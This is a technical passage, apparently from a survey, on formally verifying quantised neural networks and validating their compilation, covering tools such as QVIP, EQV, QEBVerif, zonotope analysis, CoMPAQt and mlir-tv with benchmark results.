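On a 6-bit digit classifier, where the baseline is the earlier encoding with the same underlying logic solver, the results were:

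| Largest change per pixel | Images checked | Solved by the baseline | Solved with the simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

The median time per solved image fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all the gain came from deleting impossible cases. Without that step, the solver settled 88 images instead of 318, whereas dropping either of the other two simplifications reduced the total by at most three.

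The size of this network is uncertain. Henzinger and colleagues describe two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, took the network from the same project and list a single hidden layer of 64. They reran the SMT tool on networks of both sizes. It solved almost the same percentages as in the table on the smaller network, but only 42% of images at the smallest change on the larger one. The published results therefore probably come from the smaller network.

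### Is the integer problem harder?

Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, but Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantised one is PSPACE-hard if the property is a bit-vector formula. This seems to explain why the solvers are slow. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

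The proof translates logical formulas with "for every" and "there exists" into networks. Take the formula "for every a there exists a b that differs from a", where a and b are 0 or 1. The network represents each variable by two bits, one for the case a = 0 and one for the case a = 1. One part of the network always outputs 01, the values of a in the two cases. Another part outputs its two-bit input unchanged, as the values of b. The specification is met when the two outputs differ in every position. The input 10 meets it, so the formula is true. In general, an input that meets the specification exists exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

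With k "for every" variables, the network needs numbers of 2^k bits, so 20 variables would require numbers of more than a million bits. The translation stays short only because the problem statement gives this width in binary, which takes about k digits.

Microcontrollers use 8 or 32. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate the cases that the theorem had run together. They ask whether some input that meets one specification leads to an output that meets another, and distinguish five versions of the question:

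| Network | Specification | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | Linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| Already quantised | Linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| Already quantised | Bit-vector formulas | NP-complete |
| Exact fractions, with the number format as a separate input | Linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| Exact fractions, with the number format as a separate input | Bit-vector formulas | PSPACE-hard |

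For fixed-point formats, they also proved that the last version is in PSPACE. For floating point, they could prove this only when the exponent has a constant number of bits. Without that restriction, the exact complexity is open, because adding two numbers with very different exponents means shifting one of them by very many bit positions.

The weights of an already quantised network are written out in the device's format, so a violating input in that format is also short, and running the network once is enough to check it. This puts the verification problem in NP. Neither quantisation nor bit-vector specifications alone therefore make verification harder in theory. It becomes harder only when a bit-vector specification is combined with a format whose width is part of the problem.

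Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with tools for real-valued networks. That result concerns the worst case. In practice, quantised networks are harder to verify because the leading verifiers exploit the fact that a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. An 8-bit activation is a step function with up to 256 steps, and a verifier that splits on every step soon has too many cases to check.

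### Integer programming

An integer linear program is a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi are good at these, so Zhang and colleagues translated the staircase into inequalities. One 6-bit neuron in their worked example rounds z = (9·x1 − 20·x2)/16 to the nearest integer and clamps it to the range from 0 to 63. Their tool, QVIP, gives the neuron one variable v_t for each possible output t, which is 1 if the output is t and 0 otherwise. With B as a very large number, the constraints are:

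- v_0 + v_1 + … + v_63 = 1
- y = 0·v_0 + 1·v_1 + … + 63·v_63
- z < 0.5·v_0 + 1.5·v_1 + … + 62.5·v_62 + B·v_63
- z ≥ −B·v_0 + 0.5·v_1 + … + 62.5·v_63

If v_3 is 1, all the others are 0, and the constraints reduce to y = 3 and 2.5 ≤ z < 3.5. Interval propagation removes most of the variables. If x1 lies between 6 and 14 and x2 between 0 and 6, z is at most 7.875, so only the nine outputs from 0 to 8 remain.

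Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the improved SMT tool on 6-bit digit classifiers, allowing two hours per image. When each pixel could change by up to 4, QVIP on 28 threads solved every image for a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and the SMT tool solved 54.6%. QVIP solved 87.9% with 100 neurons in that layer, but only 24.5% with 64 neurons and a second layer of 32. The SMT tool solved none for either larger network.

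Huang and colleagues needed fewer variables. They represent the rounded value by one integer n and require

n − a ≤ 0.5 and a − n ≤ 0.5 − ε.

The small number ε is needed because the solvers do not support strict inequalities. If a is always a multiple of 1/128, as in the 7-bit example, ε can be 1/128. The clamp needs a few more binary variables, and their number does not grow with the number of bits.

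Their tool EQV calls the integer solver only as a last resort. It first computes bounds in the manner of real-valued verifiers, treating each rounding as an unknown error of at most half a step and the clamp as two ReLUs. If the bounds do not prove the property, it looks for a counterexample by following gradients, and pretends for this purpose that rounding has a slope of 1. Only the remaining cases go to Gurobi, along with the bounds. For 100 digit images and 30 minutes per image, EQV reached these verdicts:

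| Hidden layers | Change up to 4: robust / unsafe / undecided | Change up to 8: robust / unsafe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 neurons | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 |
| Two of 256 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 |
| Two of 512 | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 |
| One small convolution | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 |

For small changes, most of the improvement came from the bounds. On the largest network, with a change of up to 4 and a limit of five minutes per image, they cut the number of undecided images from 97 to 16. Using twenty parallel threads improved the results by less than 10%. EQV was much faster than QVIP on networks of the same shape, but the comparison is only rough because the weights and quantisation schemes differed.

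The largest network is further from practice than its parameter count suggests. It has about 670,000 parameters, nearly as many as one of the microcontroller classifiers that Ngo compiled, but a convolutional network with that many parameters can have far more neurons because it reuses its weights at many positions. Each neuron adds its own rounding to the verification problem.

Integer programming is complete in theory, but Gurobi computes in floating point and accepts small violations of its constraints. If B is a million and a variable that should be 0 is 0.000001, their product loosens an inequality by a whole integer step. Bit-vector solvers do not have this problem. An engineer using Gurobi can keep B small with the computed bounds and confirm every counterexample by running the network, but has no equally simple way to check a reported proof.

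All these running times are from 2020 to 2023, and solvers and processors have improved since. More recent papers also cover other questions about quantised networks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers attackers who change a network's bits in memory. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) covers networks that work on graphs, and includes an experiment with an 8-bit model that has one layer and a hidden dimension of 5. The experiment required transposing the weight matrices before passing them to the verifier, ESBMC, because PyTorch stores them the other way round. If a matrix is square, skipping this step doesn't cause a crash, and the tool verifies the wrong network.

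### Training a network that is easy to verify

A developer who controls the training can make the verifier's task easier. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, train the network so that plain intervals suffice to prove its robustness. They write each input interval as a midpoint μ_i and a radius r_i. With requantisation factor M, a layer maps them as follows:

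- new midpoint: μ' = Σ w_i·μ_i + b
- new radius: r' = Σ |w_i|·r_i
- output interval: from ⌊(μ' − r')·M⌋ to ⌊(μ' + r')·M⌋, with both ends clamped

Rounding and clamping never swap the order of two numbers, so applying them to the two ends of an interval is enough to bound every value in it. For the 7-bit example, both inputs have midpoint 64 and radius 64. This gives h1 between 0 and 79, h2 between 0 and 104, and an output of at most 125 steps, or 0.977. The bound is valid but too loose to prove a limit of 0.546, as it was for the real-valued network.

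The training changes the weights until such bounds become tight. Its loss function adds a penalty whenever the upper bound of a wrong class reaches the lower bound of the correct one. The radius grows gradually from 0 to 4 pixel steps. The training computes gradients as if rounding had a slope of 1, as EQV's search does.

To verify the finished network, Lechner and colleagues first compute the bounds. If the bounds don't prove the property, they search for an attack, and if they find none, they split the widest input interval in two and repeat. The procedure is complete on integers because the splitting must end at single inputs, where the interval calculation is exact. Over the real numbers, the splitting might never end.

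The resulting 8-bit networks had three or five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The verifier had 20 seconds per image on a graphics processor and certified these percentages of the test images. The SMT figures are from Henzinger and colleagues' smaller 6-bit networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified, change up to 1 | Certified, change up to 4 | SMT, change up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
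| MNIST, digits | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 53 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 | 36 |

This result is due more to the training than to the complete verifier. Bounds and attacks alone left 3.51% of the digit images undecided at the larger change, and splitting reduced this to 3.47%.

The method failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Depending on one training parameter, Lechner and colleagues got either a network with 83.1% accuracy and no certified images, or one with 39.6% accuracy and 34.1% certified at a change of 1. They traced the failure to the clamp. During training, the ends of the intervals often hit the limits of the 8-bit range even when the actual values do not. The gradient is zero at those limits, so the network stops learning from its bounds. They suggest letting the range adapt to the intervals, which would also change the scales the device has to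 use.

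## Bounding the difference between the original and the quantised network

An engineer who already has a proof about the trained model can keep it and bound how far quantisation moves the outputs. By the margin argument, the property still holds if this error bound is smaller than the margin. The same bound works for every property that has enough margin over the same inputs. The hard part is computing a bound tight enough to be useful.

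### Subtracting ranges and tracking differences

Running a verifier on each network and subtracting the two output ranges is the obvious method, but the resulting bounds can be very loose. In the two-input example, with the weights and constant rounded to 6 fractional bits and the rest of the arithmetic exact, the trained network's output ranges from 0.1 to 0.5455 and the rounded network's from 0.09375 to 0.5381. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference between −0.452 and 0.438, while the true differences lie between −0.0079 and 0.0012.

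Subtracting the output ranges gives a loose bound because it compares the rounded network at (0, 0) with the trained network at (0, 1), whereas the margin argument only compares the two networks on the same input. A better verifier would not tighten this bound, because both ranges are already exact.

*Differential verification* follows the difference itself from layer to layer. Suppose a layer has weights W and input x in the trained model, and weights W' and input x' in the quantised network. Then

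W'·x' − W·x = W'·(x' − x) + (W' − W)·x.

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of rounding this layer's weights. Both are usually small, even when W'·x' and W·x are large. For the 6-bit example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The arguments of h1 differ by 0.005·x1 + 0.00625·x2, which lies between 0 and 0.01125. Those of h2 differ by −0.004375·x1 + 0.0025·x2, which lies between −0.004375 and 0.0025.
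2. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. Both intervals contain zero, so they still hold after it.
3. Rounding changes the output weights to 0.703125 and 0.546875, which is 0.003125 up and 0.003125 down, and lowers the constant by 0.00625.
4. The output therefore rises by at most 0.703125·0.01125 + 0.546875·0.0025 + 0.003125·0.62 − 0.00625, or about 0.0050. It falls by at most 0.546875·0.004375 + 0.003125·0.81 + 0.00625, or about 0.0112.

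The resulting interval is about 55 times narrower than the one from subtraction. It is still wider than the true interval because it combines worst cases that occur at different inputs.

### QEBVerif

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) applied this idea to networks whose weights and activations are both integers. Earlier differential tools compared two floating-point networks of the same shape, so they could handle rounded weights but not rounded activations. In a 4-bit toy network with two inputs, rounding only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044 over a small input region. Rounding the activations as well raises the maximum to 0.067.

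The second figure depends on how the device rounds ties. For one of the nine inputs in that region, a hidden neuron's value is exactly 2.5 integer steps. Rounding it to 3 gives the published maximum of 0.067, but a device that rounds ties to the even number gets 2, which raises the maximum to 0.071.

#### Differential reachability analysis

QEBVerif's first stage extends the calculation above by widening each hidden neuron's difference interval by half an integer step at each end to allow for rounding. This covers rounding to nearest with any tie rule, but not a kernel that always rounds down, whose error can be almost a whole step.

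QEBVerif also has to compare two activation functions, because the trained model applies ReLU and the quantised network clamps at both ends of its range. Over the input region, a neuron of the trained model may be always active, always inactive or undecided. Its quantised counterpart has six possible states, since it can also reach the upper limit. QEBVerif has a rule for each of the 18 combinations. For example, if both neurons are always active and the quantised one stays below its upper limit, the activation functions leave the difference unchanged. If the trained model's neuron is always inactive, the difference is the quantised neuron's output.

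The tool can store the differences as plain intervals or as linear expressions in the network's inputs. With expressions, terms common to both networks can cancel across several layers. Zhang and colleagues compared both variants against subtraction on 8-bit digit classifiers. For 30 images whose pixels could each change by up to 3 steps, the tool had to prove that the predicted class's output moved by less than 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, which makes 150 tasks per network. The table gives the average width of the computed difference interval, with the number of tasks proved in brackets.

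| Hidden layers | Subtracted ranges | Difference intervals | Difference expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 neurons | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| Two of 100 | 24.58 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| Three of 100 | 55.42 (0) | 40.84 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
| Two of 512 | 32.43 (1) | 8.99 (50) | 2.39 (128) |
| Four of 1,024 | 226.1 (0) | 226.1 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

The intervals lose their advantage as the networks get deeper, while the expressions keep most of it. The expressions take longer to compute, from just over a second on the smallest network to about four and a half minutes on the largest. In some of the unproved tasks, the property may be false.

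QEBVerif checks only the output of the predicted class, but the margin argument for a classifier also needs a bound on the error in every other output. These results therefore do not show that any classification survives quantisation. If the two-layer network with 512 neurons per layer had errors of up to 1.2 in each output, the argument would require the trained model's output for the predicted class to exceed every other output by more than 2.4 throughout the input region.

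Zhang and colleagues also tested networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and its outputs are scores for the possible manoeuvres. For one of these networks, they tried to prove error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4 around five input points. With 8-bit numbers and inputs within 3 steps of each point, they proved 24 of the 25 bounds using the expressions and none using subtraction.

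At 4 bits the order reversed, with subtraction proving 15 bounds and the expressions none. The rounding allowance is large at 4 bits and grows from layer to layer. The clamp limits a separately computed range for a quantised hidden neuron to 3.75, so that range cannot grow in the same way. Large input regions are difficult at any precision. With inputs up to 26 steps away, the expressions proved only 5 of the 25 bounds even at 10 bits.

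#### Mixed-integer programming

If the first stage cannot prove the bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks, the input region and the negated bound as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to Gurobi. If the program has no solution, the bound holds. Otherwise, the solution gives an input at which the difference violates the bound. QEBVerif can also give Gurobi the difference intervals from the first stage as extra constraints.

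Zhang and colleagues ran 2,700 tasks with a limit of one hour each. The first stage alone proved 60% of them. Adding Gurobi raised the share of settled tasks to 86%, and the extra constraints raised it to 89%.

The second stage weakens the case for bounding the difference at all, because its program contains both the whole quantised network and the whole trained model. A program that checks the property directly needs only the quantised network and doesn't depend on a margin. Spending an hour of solver time on the error bound therefore makes sense only if an engineer has a use for the bound itself.

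### Zonotopes

Debbas, Goubault and Putot, in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, replace intervals with zonotopes. A *zonotope* is the set of all points v + M·e, where v is its centre, M is a matrix, and each entry of the vector e, called a noise symbol, ranges from −1 to 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share its noise symbols, so the analysis keeps track of how their values are related.

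In the trained two-input example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2. The arguments of the two ReLUs are then

- s1 = 0.135 + 0.31·e1 − 0.175·e2
- s2 = 0.165 − 0.24·e1 + 0.405·e2

The sum of s1 and s2 is 0.3 + 0.07·e1 + 0.23·e2, which is at most 0.6. Separate intervals for s1 and s2 would allow a sum of 1.43.

A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but an activation function usually doesn't. The analysis therefore encloses the function's graph in a strip between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position within the strip. A quantised neuron rounds its value and then clamps it. The method encloses both operations at once, because enclosing them separately would add two symbols and ignore how the operations interact. It distinguishes six cases, according to where the neuron's input range lies relative to the clamp limits, and Debbas and colleagues proved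 that their strip is the narrowest possible in each case.

Suppose a neuron's value before rounding lies between −5 and 10 steps and cannot reach the upper clamp. The strip enclosing rounding and clamping together has slope 10/14.5 and extends about 1.9 steps above and below its centre line. Enclosing the rounding first and then the clamp increases this distance to about 2.1 steps.

A tighter version, the *constrained zonotope*, adds inequalities such as "the output is at least 0 and at most 10". The tool then solves two linear programs for each network output to find the smallest and largest difference. If a linear program takes longer than two seconds, the tool uses the plain zonotope's looser bound.

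Debbas and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits and compared both versions with QEBVerif's expressions. The table gives the average width of the error interval over all outputs.

| Largest input change, in steps | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
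| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

At the two smallest changes, constrained zonotopes gave intervals about 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65 to 80% less time. QEBVerif was tighter at all larger changes, and at the largest it was also slightly faster (660 milliseconds against 691). The plain version took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was on average nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif, which makes it suitable for screening many candidate networks. Part of the speed difference may be because the zonotope tool is written in Julia and QEBVerif in Python.

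The constrained zonotopes' advantage in tightness came mostly from the coarsest format. For a change of 6 steps, their interval was 5.1 wide at 6 bits, against 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly tighter, with 2.8 against 3.7. All the tests used the same input point, so the pattern may differ for other inputs.

Debbas and colleagues compute the error zonotope by propagating each network separately, with its own symbols, and subtracting at the end. Despite its name, the error zonotope therefore does not track the difference between the two networks. On the two-input example, this approach could never give an error bound below 0.45, however tight the two zonotopes were. They also tried sharing the input symbols between the networks, but the average width hardly changed. The results are probably good at small input changes because each network's own output range is still narrow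 there.

Even the narrowest average width, 1.4, is large compared with the bounds of 0.05 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues tried to prove on such networks, because an interval that wide must extend at least 0.7 from zero in one direction.

### When the bound exceeds the margin

The basic argument cannot prove the property for the 6-bit example, however precise the analysis. At (0, 1) the output falls from 0.5455 to 0.5381, so any valid error bound must be at least 0.0074, about 15 times the margin of 0.0005. The property still holds, because the rounded network's largest output is 0.5381.

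The engineer can improve the argument by using the sign of the difference. The property is an upper limit, so a decrease in the output is harmless. But at x1 = 1 and x2 ≈ 0.59, quantisation raises the output by 0.0012, which is still more than the margin.

Splitting the input square solves the problem:

- In the corner where x1 ≤ 0.25 and x2 ≥ 0.75, h1 is zero in both networks. The layer-by-layer calculation shows that the output falls by at least 0.006, so it stays below 0.546.
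- Everywhere else, the trained model's output is at most 0.534. That leaves a margin of 0.012, and the earlier calculation showed that the output rises by at most 0.0050.

The results for the two parts together prove the property, so the engineer does not have to verify the quantised network separately. However, they need the trained model's maximum on each part, which the original proof may not provide. With hundreds of inputs instead of two, the number of parts can also become unmanageable.

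### Checking the difference at run time

A classifier also doesn't need a margin if the device detects doubtful inputs at run time. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, a tool for this. Before deployment, CoMPAQt computes an upper limit on the quantised network's confidence at any input that it and the floating-point network classify differently. The limit covers the whole input space, whereas QEBVerif's bounds cover the neighbourhood of one input.

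If the quantised network's confidence exceeds this limit on the device, its class must match the floating-point network's. Otherwise the device runs the input through a network with more bits and checks again. The combined system returns the floating-point network's class for every input, so it inherits all properties that depend only on the class, including robustness. In tests on digits, tabular data and ACAS Xu, it reduced average computation by a factor of 3.8 compared with the floating-point network. Ordinary quantised networks reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4, but without correction an 8-bit ACAS Xu network could predict flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the floating-point network.

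CoMPAQt bounds the difference by mixed-integer programming over both networks, with linear constraints that link corresponding neurons. To keep the program manageable, it encloses each quantised neuron's steps in a parallelogram instead of modelling every step.

The method is poorly suited to the smallest devices because the quantised networks keep their constants and sums in floating point and the device must store several versions of the network. A real-time system would also have to allow time for an input that needs every version. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer an ensemble of low-precision networks for devices with less memory. The ensemble can return a different class from the floating-point network, but it agreed on 99.994% of test inputs and signals when its answer may be wrong.

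### Choosing the number of bits

An error bound can also guide the choice of number format before anyone quantises the network. Suppose a tool rounds every weight and the constant of the two-input example to k fractional bits, and the device rounds the hidden values and the output in the same way. Each rounding is then off by at most h = 2^−(k+1). If the inputs are exact, the output error is at most about 6.6·h:

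- 2.5·h from the hidden layer's weights, since each hidden value is off by up to 2·h and the output weights add up to 1.25
- 0.81·h from the output weights, because h1 + h2 is at most 0.81
- 1·h from the constant
- 1.25·h from rounding the hidden values
- 1·h from rounding the output

The total is 0.0004 with 13 fractional bits, which is below the margin, but 0.0008 with 12, which is not. The example therefore needs 13 fractional bits for a guarantee, which in practice means 16-bit integers.

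Requiring 13 fractional bits is very conservative, since the property also holds for some much coarser roundings. But the bound halves with every added bit, so the guarantee also covers any format with more than 13 fractional bits, whereas a property verified for one coarse format can fail in the next finer one.

*Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019) uses an SMT solver to seek this kind of guarantee. The condition covers every network whose parameters are each within δ of their trained values, so it applies to any rounding method that keeps them within δ. It does not cover rounding of activations, and the paper's largest networks had three hidden neurons.

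More recent tools choose a different precision for each part of the network. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, designed for uses such as embedded controllers, that uses mixed-integer programming to find a small precision guaranteed to meet a given rounding-error bound. Compared with earlier sound tools, it handled more benchmarks in less time, and its code needed fewer clock cycles on an FPGA, a chip with configurable logic.

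*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* describes a similar tool that produces C code. The user chooses 8-, 16- or 32-bit integers and an error threshold, and the tool solves a set of linear constraints to find the fewest fractional bits for every neuron and weight. *CEG4N* (2022) instead uses counterexamples to guide the choice of quantisation.

Fractional bits control rounding, but the format also needs enough integer bits to prevent overflow. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) addresses overflow in networks with a hidden state that evolves over time by projecting the state back into a safe set, away from values that could overflow. The projection changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the network without the projection no longer applies.

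### Reusing parts of an old proof

A team that compares several quantised versions of a network has to verify each one, even though they differ little. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) reduces this work with *templates*. A template is a set of values at an intermediate layer for which the remaining layers are known to satisfy the property.

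In the two-input example, the set with h1 between 0 and 0.1 and h2 between 0 and 0.68 is a template, because it gives an output of at most 0.544. After rounding to 6 bits, the same set gives at most 0.536, so the template is valid for the rounded network too. In the rounded network, inputs with x1 ≤ 0.1 and x2 ≤ 0.8 give h1 ≤ 0.0625 and h2 ≤ 0.65. Both ranges lie inside the template, so the verifier can stop after the hidden layer.

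FANC builds templates on the original network and adjusts them for each new version. It proves the same properties as DeepZ, the verifier it accelerates. On digit and photograph classifiers quantised to 16-bit floats, 16-bit integers or 8-bit integers, FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ, with a median speedup of 1.55. The median on pruned networks was 1.48. Ugare and colleagues define quantisation as reducing the precision of the weights, so a proof for an integer device would also need a verifier that models the rounding of activations.

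Templates can also slow verification down. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, estimate the speed-up as

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L).

Here L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer, ρ is the share of verification queries that fall inside a template, and c is the time spent building and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. For a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer and c = 0.1, verification is about 1.5 times faster if 60% of the queries fall inside the template, but about 3% slower if only 10% do.

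Few queries match when different inputs leave different neurons unstable. A template that contains all these queries must treat all those neurons as unstable, and the resulting bounds are often too loose to prove the property. The study's tool, FastCert, estimates the match rate from a few sample queries and uses it to decide whether to use templates and where to place them.

FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier method that already used templates. The comparison used many queries about one network, each allowing an attacker to change a few pixels arbitrarily, so it is not evidence of a speed-up across several quantised versions.

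### Choosing between the two strategies

The main considerations are the size of the margin and how often the team expects to use the result.

| Situation | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The margin is wide | Error bound | A fast analysis may be enough |
| The margin is narrow | New proof on the integer network | It needs no margin |
| Many properties cover the same inputs | Error bound | One bound serves all of them |
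| The number format is still open | Error bound | Added bits tighten it predictably |
| The network uses 6 bits or fewer | New proof on the integer network | Rounding errors are large, and bit-vector solvers cope best with few bits |
| The inputs vary widely | New proof, after splitting the inputs | Difference bounds grow quickly with the input region |

Neither strategy clearly scales better. QEBVerif's largest network had 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs, but the tool's first stage proved only 27 of the 150 bounds for that network at 8 bits. The exact verifiers for integer networks have mostly handled smaller networks, but they check the property directly.

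An engineer who is unsure which strategy will work can compute a difference bound with QEBVerif's first stage, which takes seconds for a network with a few hundred neurons. If the bound slightly exceeds the margin, splitting the inputs may be enough. If it is many times the margin, it is better to run the solver on the integer network alone than on a program that contains both networks.

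## Validating graph rewrites, loop transformations and memory plans

Fusing operators, reordering loops and reusing memory should not change a network's function, at least in exact arithmetic, so an engineer mainly needs evidence that the compiler made no mistake. Translation validation provides this evidence by comparing the program before and after each compiler run.

### Origin in control software

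Researchers developed translation validation in the late 1990s for embedded code. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel checked C programs that two industrial compilers had generated from Signal, a language for safety-critical control software. Each compiler had more than 20,000 lines of code and applied over 100 optimisation rules. Proving such a compiler correct would have taken a great deal of work, and the next change to the compiler would have invalidated the proof. The group instead wrote a tool, CVT, that compares each Signal program with its C code. CVT depends so little on a compiler's inner workings that it worked for both compilers.

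CVT's industrial test case was a turbine controller with 6,000 lines of Signal and more than 1,000 variables. The manufacturer, SNECMA, divided the program by hand into five modules, and CVT checked 2,355 conditions for them in about 12 minutes.

CVT proves *refinement*. A target program refines a source program if any behaviour that an observer can see in the target is also a possible behaviour of the source. The observer sees inputs and outputs but no temporary variables. To prove refinement, a validator uses a *simulation relation*, which specifies the states of the two programs that correspond to each other. The relation has to meet three conditions:

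- The initial states correspond.
- If two states correspond and the target takes a step, the source can take a step after which the states correspond again.
- Corresponding states have the same visible inputs and outputs.

By induction, the two programs then agree for as long as they run.

Pnueli and colleagues illustrate this with a countdown. The program reads a number such as 3, outputs 3, 2 and 1, and then reads the next number. In Signal, it is a set of equations between the current and the previous output. In C, it is a loop with a variable *prev*, which starts at 1. If prev ≤ 1, the loop reads a new number and outputs it. Otherwise it outputs prev − 1. In both cases it then stores the output in prev. Validation takes five steps:

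1. Give both programs a formal meaning. CVT translates each into a formula that links the state before a step to the state after it. One pass through the C loop counts as one step.
2. Relate the states. Here prev must equal the previous output of the Signal program.
3. Generate the conditions. If the states correspond and both programs receive the same input, they must produce the same output and end in corresponding states.
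4. Solve the conditions. CVT first replaces subtraction and ≤ with *uninterpreted functions*, symbols with only one rule, that equal arguments give equal results. That rule is enough here, because both programs subtract 1 from the same number.
5. Read the counterexample if a condition fails. Had the compiler written prev < 1 by mistake, the solver could return prev = 1. At that point the Signal program requires a new number, while the C program outputs 0.

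The replacement in step 4 leaves a formula about which variables are equal, so a few values per variable cover every case. For the countdown, this cuts the number of combinations from 46,656 to 32.

After a successful check, the engineer no longer has to trust the compiler, but still has to trust the solver and the validator's translation of the source and target languages into logic.

Other researchers have since applied the method to general-purpose compilers such as LLVM and to hardware. *Automated Translation Validation of a Compiler for Statically Scheduled Accelerators* (Melchert, 2025) covers a compiler for one kind of accelerator, and *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) covers the assignment of operations to such chips.

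### Checking one compilation in MLIR

MLIR is a framework for building compilers out of many intermediate representations, and te-comp is one of the compilers that use it. The validator mlir-tv, released in 2022, was the first to check MLIR transformations with an SMT solver. It compares a function before and after a transformation, without hints from the compiler.

Its formulas represent a tensor (an array with any number of axes) as an SMT array, which maps positions to values. An operation defines the value at each position of its result. For example, if t is an N×N matrix stored row by row, position i of its transpose holds the value at position (i mod N)·N + ⌊i/N⌋ of t. To refute a transformation, the solver only has to find one position where the old and new outputs differ.

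Exact floating-point arithmetic is slow for a solver to handle, because each addition becomes a large circuit of logic gates. Most tensor transformations move numbers around and don't depend on how addition works, so mlir-tv replaces the numbers with short codes. If the compiler turns a + b into b + a, for example, the two versions involve at most four different numbers, namely a, b and the two results, so 2-bit codes can express any counterexample. Addition becomes an uninterpreted function on these codes, with the rule that the order of the operands doesn't matter. If the two versions agree for every function that obeys this rule, they also agree for actual floating-point addition. This encoding was on average 13.6 times faster than the exact one.

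Long sums need another technique. SMT solvers cannot express the sum of an array of arbitrary length, so mlir-tv treats "sum" as an uninterpreted function of the whole array. By itself, that would make the sums of (x, y, z) and (z, x, y) unrelated. The validator therefore adds a condition based on hash functions, which assign a number to each element. The solver may treat two sums as different only if it finds a hash function whose total differs between the arrays:

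- For (x, y, z) and (z, x, y), the totals are always equal, so the sums must be equal too.
- For (x, x, y) and (x, y, y), a function with the value 1 for x and 0 for y gives totals of 2 and 1, so the sums may differ.

A similar condition covers sums of partial sums. Both conditions need arrays of constant length, which embedded networks have.

If a check fails or takes too long, mlir-tv repeats it in more detail. For example, it might first treat a dot product as an unknown function, and then as a sum of products.

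The developers compiled three TensorFlow Lite models with seven MLIR transformations each. They split the programs into functions of about ten instructions to keep the formulas small. mlir-tv validated all seven transformations for a text classifier. For the image classifiers SqueezeNet and MobileNet, it validated the first five, but the last two, which place tensors in memory buffers, involved operations it did not support. The memory steps therefore remained unchecked for the networks most like those on microcontrollers.

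MLIR had no official formal semantics, and writing one for the validator, mlir-tv, exposed mistakes and gaps. One simplification replaced x + 0.0 with x, which is wrong for x = −0.0 because −0.0 + 0.0 is +0.0. MLIR's developers corrected it. Some generated loops also started their sums at +0.0, which turns a sum of negative zeros into a positive zero. The checks for the three models passed only after mlir-tv was changed to treat certain positive zeros as negative. A difference in the sign of a zero cannot violate a limit such as y ≤ 0.546, but it means the results are not bit-exact.

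The documentation also did not specify whether a program may use the "fill" operation on read-only memory, and either answer makes one existing transformation wrong. If fills are not allowed, the transformation that creates them is wrong. If they are allowed, another transformation is wrong because it turns them into ordinary writes, which are not allowed on read-only memory.

### Proving a rewrite rule once

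A compiler applies the same rewrite rules to every network, so proving each rule once can save effort. Each proof must then cover tensors of any size and number of axes. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that is correct for vectors but wrong for matrices. Along each axis, the rule's left side keeps the first half of a tensor and its right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set an element to zero if all its indices are at least 1.

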